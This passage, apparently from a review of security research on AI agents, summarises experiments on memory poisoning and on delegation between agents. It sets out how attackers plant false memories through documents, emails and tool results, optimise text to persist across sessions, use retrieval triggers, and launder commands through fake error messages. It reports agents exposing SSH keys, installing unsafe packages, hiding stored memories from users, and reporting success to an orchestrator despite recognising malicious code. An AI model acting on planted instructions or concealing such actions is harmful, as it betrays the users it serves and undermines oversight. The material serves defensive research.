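| Command to remember something | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
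| Command that waits for the user to say yes | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Claim repeated so that compaction keeps it | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| False fact, with no command | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| False record of a past success | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Hostile step in a new procedure | n/a | n/a | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Average of the rows | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

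Multiplying the two rates in each row and averaging the results gives an end-to-end success rate of about 5 per cent on OpenClaw and 43 per cent on Hermes. Both agents ran on the same model, so this roughly eightfold difference comes from the harness.

Hermes writes to memory more freely than OpenClaw because its retention policy is more permissive and it compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters, a limit that a hostile document can easily reach. It also loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, so a planted entry comes back whatever the user asks. Dash and colleagues describe OpenClaw as recalling memories only when the model calls a search tool. They compared the two agents as a whole without varying each feature separately, so we can't tell how much each one contributes. Designers have good reasons for all these features, because an agent that saves and reloads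 more does better on long jobs.

### Commands and plausible facts

Some of the planted texts in MPBench contain commands, while others only contain false claims. For example, a document about an office network might present the attacker's login page as the standard one. False claims are harder to filter out because a filter can look for commands, whereas a false claim reads like any other sentence. The filters that Dash and colleagues tried missed more of the false claims than the commands.

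Dash and colleagues conclude that commands and other conspicuous attacks work better than inconspicuous ones on OpenClaw, and that the gap is narrow on Hermes. The averages support this. On OpenClaw, the three conspicuous kinds, which include the repeated claims, got into memory about 44 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for the two inconspicuous kinds. On Hermes, the figures were 68 and 65 per cent.

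OpenClaw stored a bare command to remember something less often than a false record of a past success, and Hermes stored bare commands least often of the six kinds of attack. The model may have learned in training to distrust documents that tell it what to remember, although Dash and colleagues didn't test this. Both agents stored a command that waits for the user's "yes", as in Rehberger's attack on Gemini, much more often than a bare command. Once stored, though, bare commands influenced later sessions far more often than false facts did.

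In MPBench's email, Slack and web-browsing cases, the researchers placed the hostile text beside the user's request instead of having the agent fetch it. They labelled the text as outside data and told the agent not to trust it. A real inbox has no such label, so write rates in real use could be higher. They could also be lower, because a model wrote the test cases from templates and real pages contain more distracting material. Later results from commercial models suggest that other models might behave quite differently from GPT-OSS-120B.

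### Three stages and six models

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that were current in the spring of 2026, and measured separately whether a false memory was written, recalled and used. The test set had 700 pairs, each made up of a realistic document and a false memory about the user. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, court decisions, patents and emails. In 500 pairs, the false memory concerned the user's tastes, opinions or circumstances, such as a preference for a brand of drink. In the other 200, it concerned what an agent should do, such as leave a clause out of every offer letter. The attack was a single template that could hold any of these memories. One model proposed wordings for the template and revised them after reading criticism of the failures.

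Pulipaka and colleagues also compared two ways of managing memory. In one, the assistant called a memory tool itself, and in the other, a separate memory manager monitored the conversation and selected what to keep. The table shows the share of pairs in which the false memory was saved to memory.

| Model | Preferences and beliefs: own tool | Preferences and beliefs: separate manager | Agent actions: own tool | Agent actions: separate manager |
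|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

The separate manager stored fewer false memories in every comparison, but usually still too many to be reassuring. Sonnet 4.6 was by far the most resistant model and often explicitly refused to write the memory. Part of the difference between models comes from the harness. GPT-5.5 stored nearly everything when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of OpenAI's products, but less when they used Anthropic's or Google's style.

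The wording of the attack also mattered. An earlier attack hid the false memory in an invented user review. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, each using its own tool, stored that memory in under 5 per cent of the preference cases, and Sonnet 4.6 never stored it.

Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that memories about actions are harder to plant than memories about preferences. But they developed the template on 125 pairs, all of the preference type, so the difference may instead arise because the template suits preferences better.

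To test recall and use, the researchers placed 400 of the false memories in a store among harmless ones, whether or not the model would have written them. They did this partly because Sonnet 4.6 stored so few that its rates for recall and use would have been almost meaningless. Another model then chose which memories to recall for each new session.

Planted memories were recalled and used far more often when the later session was on a related subject. For memories about actions, recall rates were 94 to 98 per cent in related sessions, depending on the model that was answering, and 13 to 18 per cent in unrelated ones. Once the memory was in the context, the agent acted on it in 60 to 89 per cent of related tasks and 6 to 17 per cent of unrelated ones. For preferences and beliefs, use rates were 42 to 85 per cent in related conversations and no more than 6 per cent in unrelated ones. Pulipaka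 and colleagues think that a false memory works best when it looks like useful background, because the model can follow it and still appear to do what the user asked.

A model that readily stores false memories doesn't necessarily rely on them. GPT-5.4 stored nearly every false preference with its own tool but used only 42 per cent of them in related conversations. Sonnet 4.6 stored fewer but used 69 per cent of them.

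### Multiplying the stages

Multiplying the write, recall and use rates gives a rough end-to-end success rate for each model. For a memory about actions, with a separate manager and a related later task, the figures for GPT-5.5 are

$$0.465 \times 0.96 \times 0.79 \approx 0.35,$$

or about 35 per cent. For Sonnet 4.6 they are

$$0.055 \times 0.94 \times 0.60 \approx 0.03,$$

or about 3 per cent. Nearly all of the difference arises at the write step. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 come out at about 50 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 63. For an unrelated later task, the figure for GPT-5.5 falls to under 1 per cent.

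Pulipaka and colleagues also report measured end-to-end rates. For actions and related tasks, these range from 3.0 to 66.0 per cent across the models, close to the 3 to 63 per cent calculated by multiplication.

The match may be partly luck. Pulipaka and colleagues mention the separate manager only for the recall step when they describe the measured range, and their results for preferences suggest that the models' own tools wrote the memories. The measured range for preferences is 41.0 to 73.9 per cent. Multiplying with the tools' write rates gives 39 to 78 per cent, which is close, whereas the separate manager's write rate would put Sonnet 4.6 at about 9 per cent. If the models' own tools also wrote the memories for actions, the products to compare with the measured 3.0 to 66.0 per cent run from 4 to 79 per cent. Multiplication would then still rank Sonnet 4.6 as by far the safest model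 but overstate the highest rates. It could easily overstate them because the researchers measured recall and use on memories they had inserted themselves, and a model may be less likely to act on the particular memories it stores itself.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their attacks on the live websites. The false memory reached the store in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude with Sonnet 4.6, and 22 of 25 on Kimi. The researchers drew the 25 from attacks that had already worked in simulation, so these aren't general success rates. In simulation, Sonnet 4.6 had stored only 6.5 per cent of the false memories about actions. If 96 per cent of those successful attacks also work on the live site, they account for a live write rate of about 6 per cent. Attacks that failed in simulation might add to this, but the sample excluded them. The live tests show that the simulated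 assistants resembled the real ones, which was in doubt because the researchers had built some of the simulations from leaked or reconstructed prompts. The reported live results cover only the write step.

A language model scored the main experiments. It agreed with human annotators 97.5 per cent of the time on actions. Agreement was weaker on preferences and beliefs, with a weighted kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Judging whether a false belief about the user has influenced a piece of advice is often hard, so the use rates for preferences are less certain than those for actions.

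### When the poison is already in the files

Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored a false memory about actions, but once one was in its context, the model acted on it in 60 per cent of related tasks. The model resists mainly when writing to memory, so an attacker who can put text there another way, as Cisco's package did, avoids most of that resistance. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) measured what coding agents do once an attacker's text is in memory.

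The researchers created a workspace for a fictional software engineer and put hostile instructions directly into its memory files. They tested Anthropic's Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. One instruction told the agent to add code that reads and prints the user's private SSH key, a login credential, with the excuse that a licence audit required it. The second told it to use an old software package with known security holes. The third told it to recommend a particular credit card whenever the user asked about money. They then ran each combination ten times, giving the agent an ordinary task each time.

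| Model | Expose the private key | Install the unsafe package | Recommend the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The stronger model in each pair never exposed the key, but both of these stronger models usually installed the package, which looks like a routine part of setting up a project. GPT-5.2's score of zero for the package is misleading because it accepted the instruction, even though it never ran the installation. In one example, it copied the instruction into the file that Codex loads automatically and left the user to carry it out.

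Ten trials leave a lot of room for chance. A model that complied 26 per cent of the time would refuse all ten times in about one experiment in twenty. When the researchers ran the key test on Haiku 4.5 again as the start of a longer sequence, it complied 60 per cent of the time instead of 80. Each instruction also sat in a different file, so the columns don't separate the effect of the goal from that of the location.

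In the longer sequences, the agent did a task that could trigger the hostile instruction, then an unrelated task, then another that could trigger it. Haiku 4.5 exposed the key in 60 per cent of the first tasks and in all of the last ones. By then the project contained the code from the first task, which made the instruction look like normal practice. Opus 4.7 refused every time but left the instruction in the file in all ten sequences, while GPT-5.2 replaced it with a security rule in all ten. Caution about editing a user's files is reasonable, but it leaves the instruction for the next session, which may run on a cheaper and weaker model.

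Developers cannot delete a hostile instruction they don't know about. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura and Güler (2026) tested whether agents disclose the influence of a malicious memory file that encourages insecure code. Claude Code, running the newer Sonnet 5.5, named the file in about two thirds of its final messages. OpenCode, another coding agent, mentioned it almost only in its reasoning, not in the message the developer reads. Agents could also flag the file as an attack and still write vulnerable code.

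### One email and no second attempt

Gadgil and colleagues also tried to get the agents to write hostile text from outside material into their own memory files. They report that this didn't easily succeed, but give no success rate. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, put much more work into the attack and succeeded most of the time with a single email.

Their attack, MemGhost, succeeds only if the agent stores the false memory, doesn't reveal this to the user in its visible reply, and acts differently in a later session because of the memory. The attacker can't watch the victim's agent or try again, so Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model in advance to write the emails, using a simulated agent to test each draft and another model to score the result. The trained model then wrote one email for each new false memory.

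The test cases cover risks such as financial loss and harm to health. In each one, the attacker's email arrives among harmless ones on a real mail server. The agent reads the emails either because the user asks it to or as part of a scheduled check. A related question follows in a new session.

In 56 test cases not used in training, MemGhost achieved all three aims against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 87.5 per cent of the time during scheduled checks and 75.0 per cent when the user had asked for the inbox. Against an agent that the researchers built with Anthropic's development kit and ran on Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 71.4 and 48.2 per cent. Simple hand-written attacks scored zero against both models, consistent with what Gadgil and colleagues found. Emails written for one kind of agent also worked on others, with 82.1 per cent success against Hermes during scheduled checks.

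These results seem to conflict with the earlier ones, in which only about 5 per cent of the attacks in MPBench succeeded against OpenClaw and Sonnet 4.6 stored hardly any of Pulipaka and colleagues' false memories about actions. The models, harnesses and false memories differ between the studies, but the attacker's effort probably explains much of the gap. MemGhost writes a new email for each memory, whereas Pulipaka and colleagues used one template for all of theirs. MemGhost's training also rewarded it five times as much for reaching the files that OpenClaw loads in every session as for reaching entries that the agent would have to search for. A false memory in those files skips the recall step that protected OpenClaw in MPBench. A low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model or an agent is safe.

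However, the choice of cases raises MemGhost's success rates. Zhang and colleagues began with 200 false memories, inserted each one directly into OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and kept only the 108 that changed its behaviour as intended. If the other 92 would always have failed, the success rate over all 200 would be about 47 per cent, not 87.5. The same small model, GPT-5.4-nano, scored the emails in training and judged the final results, so MemGhost may have partly learned to produce what that model scores as a success. The test mail server also had no spam filter. Zhang and colleagues point out that a hostile email can come from a legitimate account and pass every check on its sender, but a filter would presumably still have caught some of these emails.

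Concealment was the weakest part of the attack. MiniMax-M2.5 stored the false memory in 98.2 per cent of the cases where the user had asked the agent to check the inbox, but full success was only 21.4 per cent because the model tended to include its reasoning in its replies. Zhang and colleagues also tested user messages that asked the agent to say what it had checked and done. With this request, full success against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 fell from 75.0 to 1.8 per cent. The agent still stored the false memory in 67.9 per cent of cases, so the request helps only if the user reads the answer and then removes the entry. It also doesn't protect scheduled checks, because no user is there to make the request.

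Every run started from a clean workspace, and the later question came before the agent had done much else. An agent in daily use has months of other notes, which might make a false memory harder to find or overwrite it.

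## Experiments on how long a false memory lasts

In most experiments so far, researchers planted a false memory and soon afterwards gave the agent a task that could trigger it. An agent in daily use does many other tasks first, and each one adds entries to its memory. These newer entries may crowd out the planted one, rewrite it or copy it. A false memory that affects most tasks for months is a much bigger problem than one that affects a single task a week later.

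Yang and colleagues built MemoryDojo to track planted text through long stretches of ordinary work. They found that a single poisoned tool result could still influence an agent dozens of sessions later. How often this happened depended heavily on the memory system and what else was stored in it.

### One tool result, then ordinary work

MemoryDojo contains 155 sequences of tasks, called trajectories, in office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. Each task runs in a new session with a fresh context. In 93 of the trajectories, all the tasks come from one domain, and each trajectory has 3 to 35 sessions. Another 31 mix the four domains and have up to 60 sessions. The last 31 repeat the mixed trajectories with a long history of harmless conversations already in the agent's memory.

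The attacker's text appears once, at the end of one tool result, normally in the first session. The attacker wants the agent to do something easy to check, such as send a particular email, transfer 10 dollars to a particular account or recommend a particular hotel.

The memory system processes the record of each session when the session ends, much like the compaction channel that Dash and colleagues describe, so the agent never has to decide that the planted text is worth saving. This probably helps explain why four of the five memory systems stored at least part of the text in over 95 per cent of runs.

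Yang and colleagues use two main measures of harm. Let $z_{j,t}$ be 1 if the agent does what the attacker wanted in session $t$ of run $j$, and 0 otherwise, counting only the $L_j$ sessions after the one with the planted text. Over $n$ runs, the share of runs ever affected is

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\Big[\sum_{t} z_{j,t} \ge 1\Big],$$

and the share of later tasks affected is

$$K = \frac{\sum_{j}\sum_{t} z_{j,t}}{\sum_{j} L_j}.$$

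The first measure shows whether the attack ever worked, and the second how much of the agent's later work it spoiled. $K$ is also the recall rate multiplied by the use rate, if the agent never does what the attacker wants by chance. (The recall rate here covers all later sessions, including those in runs where nothing reached the store, so it already contains the write rate.)

The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on the single-domain trajectories. In each cell, the first figure is for a plain planted text and the second for an optimised one.

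| Memory system | Write rate | Recall rate | Use rate | Later tasks affected | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.92% → 97.85% | 89.84% → 93.37% | 23.39% → 47.13% | 21.02% → 44.01% | 45.70% → 70.97% |
| Graphiti | 98.39% → 100% | 33.43% → 30.61% | 23.21% → 30.41% | 7.76% → 9.31% | 24.73% → 30.11% |
| Letta | 98.92% → 95.70% | 64.88% → 72.21% | 23.59% → 64.06% | 15.30% → 46.26% | 16.67% → 50.54% |
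| Mem0 | 60.75% → 77.42% | 56.70% → 71.65% | 13.93% → 29.33% | 7.90% → 21.02% | 14.52% → 39.78% |
| Memora | 97.85% → 98.92% | 86.18% → 92.81% | 23.65% → 32.07% | 20.38% → 29.76% | 38.71% → 66.67% |

The two measures can rank the systems differently. With plain text, Letta had the second-lowest share of affected runs but the third-lowest share of affected tasks. The attack affected few runs in Letta, but in those it probably affected most of the tasks that followed. In A-MEM, it affected many more runs but fewer of the tasks in each.

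To optimise the text, a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read a description of the memory system and proposed drafts. Yang and colleagues tried each draft on practice tasks with different tools from those in the benchmark, and told the model whether the draft had failed when the system wrote the memory, when it recalled it or when the agent responded. The largest gains came at the response stage. Letta's use rate rose from 24 to 64 per cent, while its recall rate rose by only 7 percentage points. An attacker would need to know or guess which memory system the victim uses, but could easily practise on all five because they are open source.

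### Why memory systems differ

Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts from each session and stores only those facts. In about 40 per cent of runs with plain text, the extraction dropped the attacker's text entirely. Graphiti loses the text later, during search. It keeps a full account of each session and builds a graph of people, things and the relations between them, but a search returns only the relations. In one banking run, Graphiti had stored the attacker's text word for word, but the relations it returned left out the instruction.

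A-MEM and Memora tend to retrieve the original planted text. A-MEM stores a note on each session, links it to related notes, and returns linked notes along with those that match the request. Memora extracts facts but keeps a link from each fact to the session it came from. In one example, a search returned twelve facts, none of which was the planted text. But one harmless fact was linked to the session in which the agent had read the attacker's text, and Memora added that session to the context. A filter that checked only the search results would have missed the planted text.

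Letta has a small core memory that it loads into every session and larger stores that it searches. In one run, the attacker's instruction about an email entered the core memory in the first session and was still at the top of the retrieved memories before session 20.

These explanations fit the figures and the runs that Yang and colleagues inspected, but the experiment doesn't isolate the mechanisms. The systems also differ in how much they return, from five notes in A-MEM to twenty facts in Mem0.

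The share of later tasks affected also depends on the model. Yang and colleagues tried the same optimised texts on three other models. Graphiti had the lowest share with all three, but the order of the other systems changed. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta recalled planted text in every later task, but the agent acted on it in only 15 per cent. With GPT-5.4-mini, Memora had 49 per cent of later tasks affected, compared with 30 per cent with Luna, even though the texts had been optimised against Luna.

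### The original entry and its copies

Planted text can last in two ways. In *persistence*, the entry written in the first session stays in the store, and the agent retrieves it later. In *propagation*, a later session writes the attacker's content into a new entry or an existing, previously harmless one.

MemoryDojo leaves retrieved memories out of the record it sends to the memory system, so the same text isn't stored again merely because the agent retrieved it. But if the agent obeys the instruction, a record of that goes into the store. Some systems also revise old entries when new ones arrive.

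With plain text, 60 to 82 per cent of the sessions in which planted content came back involved only the original entry. The rest included copies, usually alongside the original. Optimised text spread more, raising the share of these sessions that included a copy from 23 to 54 per cent in Letta and from 40 to 63 per cent in A-MEM.

Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent is more likely to follow an instruction that appears in several entries because the repetition makes it look like an established requirement. It is at least as plausible that obedience produces the copies, since an agent that follows the instruction more often also writes more records of following it. Yang and colleagues observed only that copies and obedience rose together. An experiment that deleted the copies and left the original could distinguish the two explanations.

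Copies of a false memory make it harder to clean up after an attack. A user who deletes the planted entry may leave behind a note that the agent sent the weekly email to this address as usual. That note looks more trustworthy than the original entry because it records something the agent really did.

### A store with honest entries in it

The single-domain runs favour the attacker because memory starts empty and every later task is in the attacker's chosen domain. The mixed trajectories remove the second advantage by including tasks from other domains. They appear to use the optimised texts, since Letta's use rate on tasks in the chosen domain was 66 per cent, close to its rate with optimised text in the table above. The attack affected 11 to 38 per cent of tasks in the chosen domain, depending on the memory system, and 0 to 6 per cent of tasks in other domains. The memory systems still retrieved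 the planted text fairly often on those other tasks (in two thirds of them with A-MEM), but the agent seldom acted on it. Pulipaka and colleagues found a similar drop in use when the later task was unrelated.

The last set of trajectories also no longer starts with an empty memory. Before the first task, the memory system takes in about 50 earlier conversations, or roughly 500 messages. The right comparison is with the same mixed trajectories without that history. In each cell, the first figure is without the history and the second is with it.

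| Memory system | Recall rate | Later tasks affected | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 69.99% → 37.98% | 8.24% → 4.66% | 46.77% → 31.45% |
| Graphiti | 13.17% → 5.32% | 2.73% → 1.54% | 25.00% → 12.90% |
| Letta | 55.66% → 7.94% | 14.29% → 0% | 37.90% → 0% |
| Mem0 | 38.02% → 19.38% | 6.43% → 2.58% | 32.26% → 21.77% |
| Memora | 74.42% → 44.18% | 8.44% → 5.32% | 60.48% → 45.16% |

The history hardly changed how often the systems stored the planted text. It mainly gave the text more competition at the recall step. For A-MEM and Memora, the use rate stayed at about 12 per cent, so the text was as dangerous as before once the systems recalled it.

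Letta changed most, from the highest share of tasks affected to none. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories influence what Letta promotes to its core memory and how it words it. A separate experiment on the single-domain trajectories is consistent with this. When the optimised text arrived halfway through instead of at the start, the share of later tasks affected fell from 46 to 7 per cent for Letta, but only from 44 to 32 per cent for A-MEM, and it rose slightly for Mem0. It seems to be hard to get text into an always-loaded memory that already has other content, and hard to dislodge it afterwards. In the mixed trajectories without a history, the attack's effect faded over the sessions in the other four systems but held at about 15 per cent of tasks in Letta, even more than 30 sessions later. Only six of the 31 trajectories are long enough to show this.

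Letta's rate of zero comes from 124 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be 1 or 2 per cent. The earlier conversations were also general chat on topics such as which documentaries to watch. A real user's store would contain entries about the same kinds of task, which might compete more strongly with the planted text.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested on a small scale how planted memories compete with honest ones. They repeated MINJA, the attack that plants memories through ordinary queries, on an agent that answers questions about hospital records and shares one memory among all staff. The attacker wanted questions about one patient to return another patient's data. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62 per cent of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory held six honest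 entries, two of them about the same patient, the attack succeeded less than 7 per cent of the time on GPT-4o-mini and never on Llama.

This agent retrieves the three entries that need the fewest single-character changes to match the question. The planted entries mention both patients' numbers, so a genuine entry that mentions only the right patient's number is usually a closer match. Doubling the number of attack queries from two to four made no significant difference, but retrieving ten entries instead of three did, raising the attack's success rate to 38 per cent on GPT-4o-mini and 27 per cent on Llama.

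The store held ten entries, six honest and four planted, so at that setting the agent was presumably reading almost all of them. The attack was still less effective than it had been with an empty memory. Honest entries therefore seem to help by keeping planted ones out of the context and, when both are present, by giving the model correct examples to follow.

Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be much harder in a real hospital with millions of records, but they tested only one pair of patients and two small models. The difficulty depends on what the records are about, and a store of millions may contain nothing about a patient who arrived this morning. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), which introduced MINJA, notes that an attacker can plant the entry immediately before the victim's question. This leaves no time for newer entries to bury it,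 but any honest entries already in the store remain.

### An attack built for a crowded store

Honest entries protect the agent only if they match the request better than the planted one does. Wang, Chen and Yang (2026), in *MemPoison*, designed an attack to win that contest. (A benchmark by Gao and colleagues (2026) has the same name but is a different piece of work.)

The attack relies on a trigger, a short phrase that makes the system retrieve the planted entry whenever a later request contains that phrase. Memory systems that select and rewrite what they store tend to break triggers. They may discard the phrase as noise, store it separately from the false claim, or reword it. MINJA succeeded 1 to 26 per cent of the time on three such systems, each starting with 2,000 legitimate entries, compared with 6 to 45 per cent on a store that kept every text verbatim.

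Wang and colleagues made three changes. They linked the trigger to the false claim in one coherent statement, so that the memory system would store the two together. They made the trigger resemble a name, because models usually copy names exactly when they summarise. They also chose the trigger so that any text containing it gets an embedding close to that of the planted entry and far from those of ordinary entries. With one planted entry, the attack succeeded 77 to 95 per cent of the time.

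As the store grew from 1,000 to 7,000 genuine entries, the planted entry still came first in over 95 per cent of searches that contained the trigger. Wang and colleagues also ran up to 40 rounds of harmless conversation while the memory system merged, updated or deleted entries, and the attack still succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time. Repeated merging damaged the genuine memories more than the planted one, and the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 93 to 81 per cent.

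These rates can't be compared directly with MemoryDojo's 5 per cent, because they count only requests that contain the trigger. The attacker still has to get the trigger phrase to the agent, for instance by hiding it in a page that the user asks about. If one request in a hundred contained the phrase, an attack with a 95 per cent success rate would affect just under 1 per cent of all requests. When Wang and colleagues planted the false claim without a trigger, the systems stored it at least 87 per cent of the time, but it never came first in a search.

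The attacker in these tests also has an advantage over a stranger who sends an email, because the planted text arrives as part of a conversation with the agent. In a test on Hermes, the attacker presented a harmful medical recommendation as the user's own preference. Most models stored it and later acted on it in 71 to 100 per cent of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 stored it in only 20 per cent of attempts, and the whole attack succeeded in 12 per cent. When a separate memory system wrote the memories and Opus 4.6 only answered questions, the attack succeeded in 88 per cent. Like Sonnet 4.6 in the earlier experiments, Opus 4.6 resisted mainly when writing to memory.

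### What a single-session test misses

The usual test for prompt injection puts hostile text in front of an agent and checks whether the agent obeys it in the same session. Yang and colleagues measured this as well as the effect on later sessions. In the single-domain runs with Graphiti, optimising the text cut its immediate success rate from 23 to 4 per cent of runs but raised the share of runs affected later from 25 to 30 per cent. With Mem0, the immediate rate fell from 21 to 10 per cent while the later rate rose from 15 to 40. Testing only the same session would therefore make the optimised text look like the weaker attack. The text was optimised only for its effect on later sessions, so the process did not reward an immediate effect, which might give the attack away.

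Some attacks are designed to take effect late. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting changes in an agent's memory, lists several, including one that takes effect only when a sensitive topic comes up and one that plants fragments that are harmless until the agent retrieves them together. A researcher at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary studied the timing of such attacks in 2,614 simulated trajectories. Their article in The Conversation, republished by the technology site Stuff, describes four types: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggers and slow drift. Backdoor triggers and slow drift could escape tests that examined one step at a time and became apparent only in later interactions. Some attacks made the agent look more suspicious at one point and less so at the next before taking effect, so a good result at the second check would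 have been misleading.

The account is evidence of when attacks become visible, but it gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how often they work. The trajectories were also simulated attacks from the start, so they are useful for testing a detector but not for estimating how common slow attacks are.

Changing the subject hides an attack more than it weakens it. A tester who follows a poisoned banking session with a travel question will probably see nothing wrong, but the planted entry will still be there when the user next makes a payment. An attack that depends on a trigger is hidden in the same way when the trigger is missing. Legitimate entries about the same subject do weaken an attack, because they compete with the planted text on the tasks where it would do harm. So does a memory system that discards the planted instruction before it reaches the agent. But this protection is partial,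 and it can make the attack harder to find. With Memora and a store full of earlier conversations, the attack affected only about one later task in nineteen, but 45 per cent of the runs went wrong at some point. A test that checked a single later task would usually miss the attack.

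## Experiments on delegation between agents

A poisoned memory reaches later sessions of the same agent. Delegation can carry planted text to a different agent within minutes.

Experiments on delegation cover three failures. A sub-agent's report may contain false content, such as the wrong name for the designer of a machine. It may contain hostile instructions, which the next agent carries out. The next agent may also give a message more authority than its source deserves, because the message comes from a trusted agent or contains a claim that someone has approved the task. As with planted memories, a filter for commands would catch only the hostile instructions, at best.

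### How an error message becomes an order

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, showed how a sub-agent can pass an attacker's request to the orchestrator as a trusted result. In their simplest example, the user asks a system of agents what is in a file that came from the attacker, perhaps as an email attachment. The orchestrator passes the request to an agent that reads files. The file contains a fake error message stating that the file must be run as a program to be read, and the file-reading agent reports this as its result. The orchestrator then tells an agent that can run code to run the file, which gives the attacker control of the user's computer.

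Triedman and colleagues distinguish data, the content an agent fetches, from metadata, such as error messages and progress reports. An orchestrator uses metadata to decide which agent to call next. A system that can work around errors finishes more tasks, but the attack exploits that ability. As in the ServiceNow demonstration, one agent reads the hostile text and another can act on it.

The researchers tested three open-source toolkits for building systems of agents (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT) with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Gemini 1.5 models. In the main test, a web page led the system to download the hostile file. The system ran the attacker's program in 45 to 64 per cent of trials, depending on the toolkit and the type of orchestrator. These are the paper's averages over the models, but averaging its rates for individual models gives somewhat higher figures. Three older prompt-injection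 templates succeeded in at most 1 per cent of trials. GPT-4o never ran such a program when a user asked for one directly, but it did so in 58 to 90 per cent of the laundering trials.

The comparison with prompt injection is less clear-cut than it appears from these figures. A fake error message in a web page is itself an indirect prompt injection in the field's usual sense of the term, so the experiment compared an attack designed for these toolkits with three that weren't. The models are also several generations old, so the success rates are mostly of historical interest.

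An agent's warning or refusal protects the user only if it reaches the agent that decides whether to run the code. In the logs of several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings into the code, but it reported success to the orchestrator, which then had the code run. In one AutoGen run, an agent refused to write the program, a second agent wrote it with a comment not to run it, and a third ran it.

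Passing hostile instructions through another agent doesn't always make them more effective. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) found that instructions in messages between agents succeeded in 31 per cent of attempts, compared with 43 per cent for instructions in tool results. They tested a single six-agent system of their own, used older models, and reported each attack's highest success rate among three models. The two groups of attacks also differed in content, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of the route alone.

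### A forged record and a cheaper reader

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, studied false content that contained no instructions. They asked agents questions about 180 invented facts, such as who designed a machine. For each question, a folder of files held a genuine record with the correct answer, and the attacker had added one or more forged records that supported a wrong answer.

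Each forgery was dated earlier than the record it claimed to correct and lacked the catalogue line that every genuine record had, and a careful reader could notice both flaws. One type of forgery was a notice that the original record had been amended. Another was an annotation in which a senior archivist claimed that people had misread the record. A third repeated the false claim in several sources, and a combined version used all three approaches in five documents.

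In Claude Code, the orchestrator was Opus 5 and the weaker sub-agent was Haiku 4.5. In Codex, the orchestrator was GPT-5.6 Sol and the weaker sub-agent was GPT-5.6 Terra. The orchestrator either searched the files itself or had to send a sub-agent to do it. The table shows how many of the 180 questions received the attacker's answer. A dash marks a test that Wang and Mannby did not run.

| Product and forgery | Orchestrator alone | Weaker model alone | Orchestrator with weaker sub-agent | Orchestrator with equal sub-agent |
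|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, annotation | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, combined | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, correction notice | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Claude Code, correction notice without the flaws | 175 | – | 173 | – |
| Codex, annotation | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, combined | 99 | – | 122 | – |
| Codex, correction notice | 172 | – | 180 | – |
| Codex, correction notice without the flaws | 180 | – | 180 | – |
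| Codex, repeated claim | 0 | – | 0 | – |

Opus 5 accepted the combined forgery once when it read the files itself and 75 times when it relied on Haiku 4.5. Codex's errors on the annotation forgery rose from 0 to 44.

Two controls indicate that delegation alone doesn't explain these errors. There was at most one error in 180 when the sub-agent was the same model as the orchestrator, and delegating to the weaker sub-agent produced no errors when the store contained no forgery. The harm therefore came from having the weaker model read evidence that included a forgery.

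Wang and Mannby found the same pattern in their own simple harness, with 553 errors in 900 trials using weaker sub-agents and 11 in 540 using equally capable ones. That gap probably overstates the risk in current products, because the weaker sub-agents included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, which are much older than the models that delegated to them. A small repeat of the kind of task used with Claude Code and Codex, set in an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive, produced 0 errors in 59 trials without delegation and 32 in 60 with it.

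The products were unmodified except that the orchestrator had to delegate. In Claude Code, the researchers removed the orchestrator's file tools, and in Codex they told it to use a sub-agent and checked that it did. Anthropic and OpenAI both recommend sub-agents for searching many files, so the arrangement is realistic. But in ordinary use an orchestrator can also open a file that looks odd itself, and it is unknown how often it would do so.

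### What the sub-agent's report leaves out

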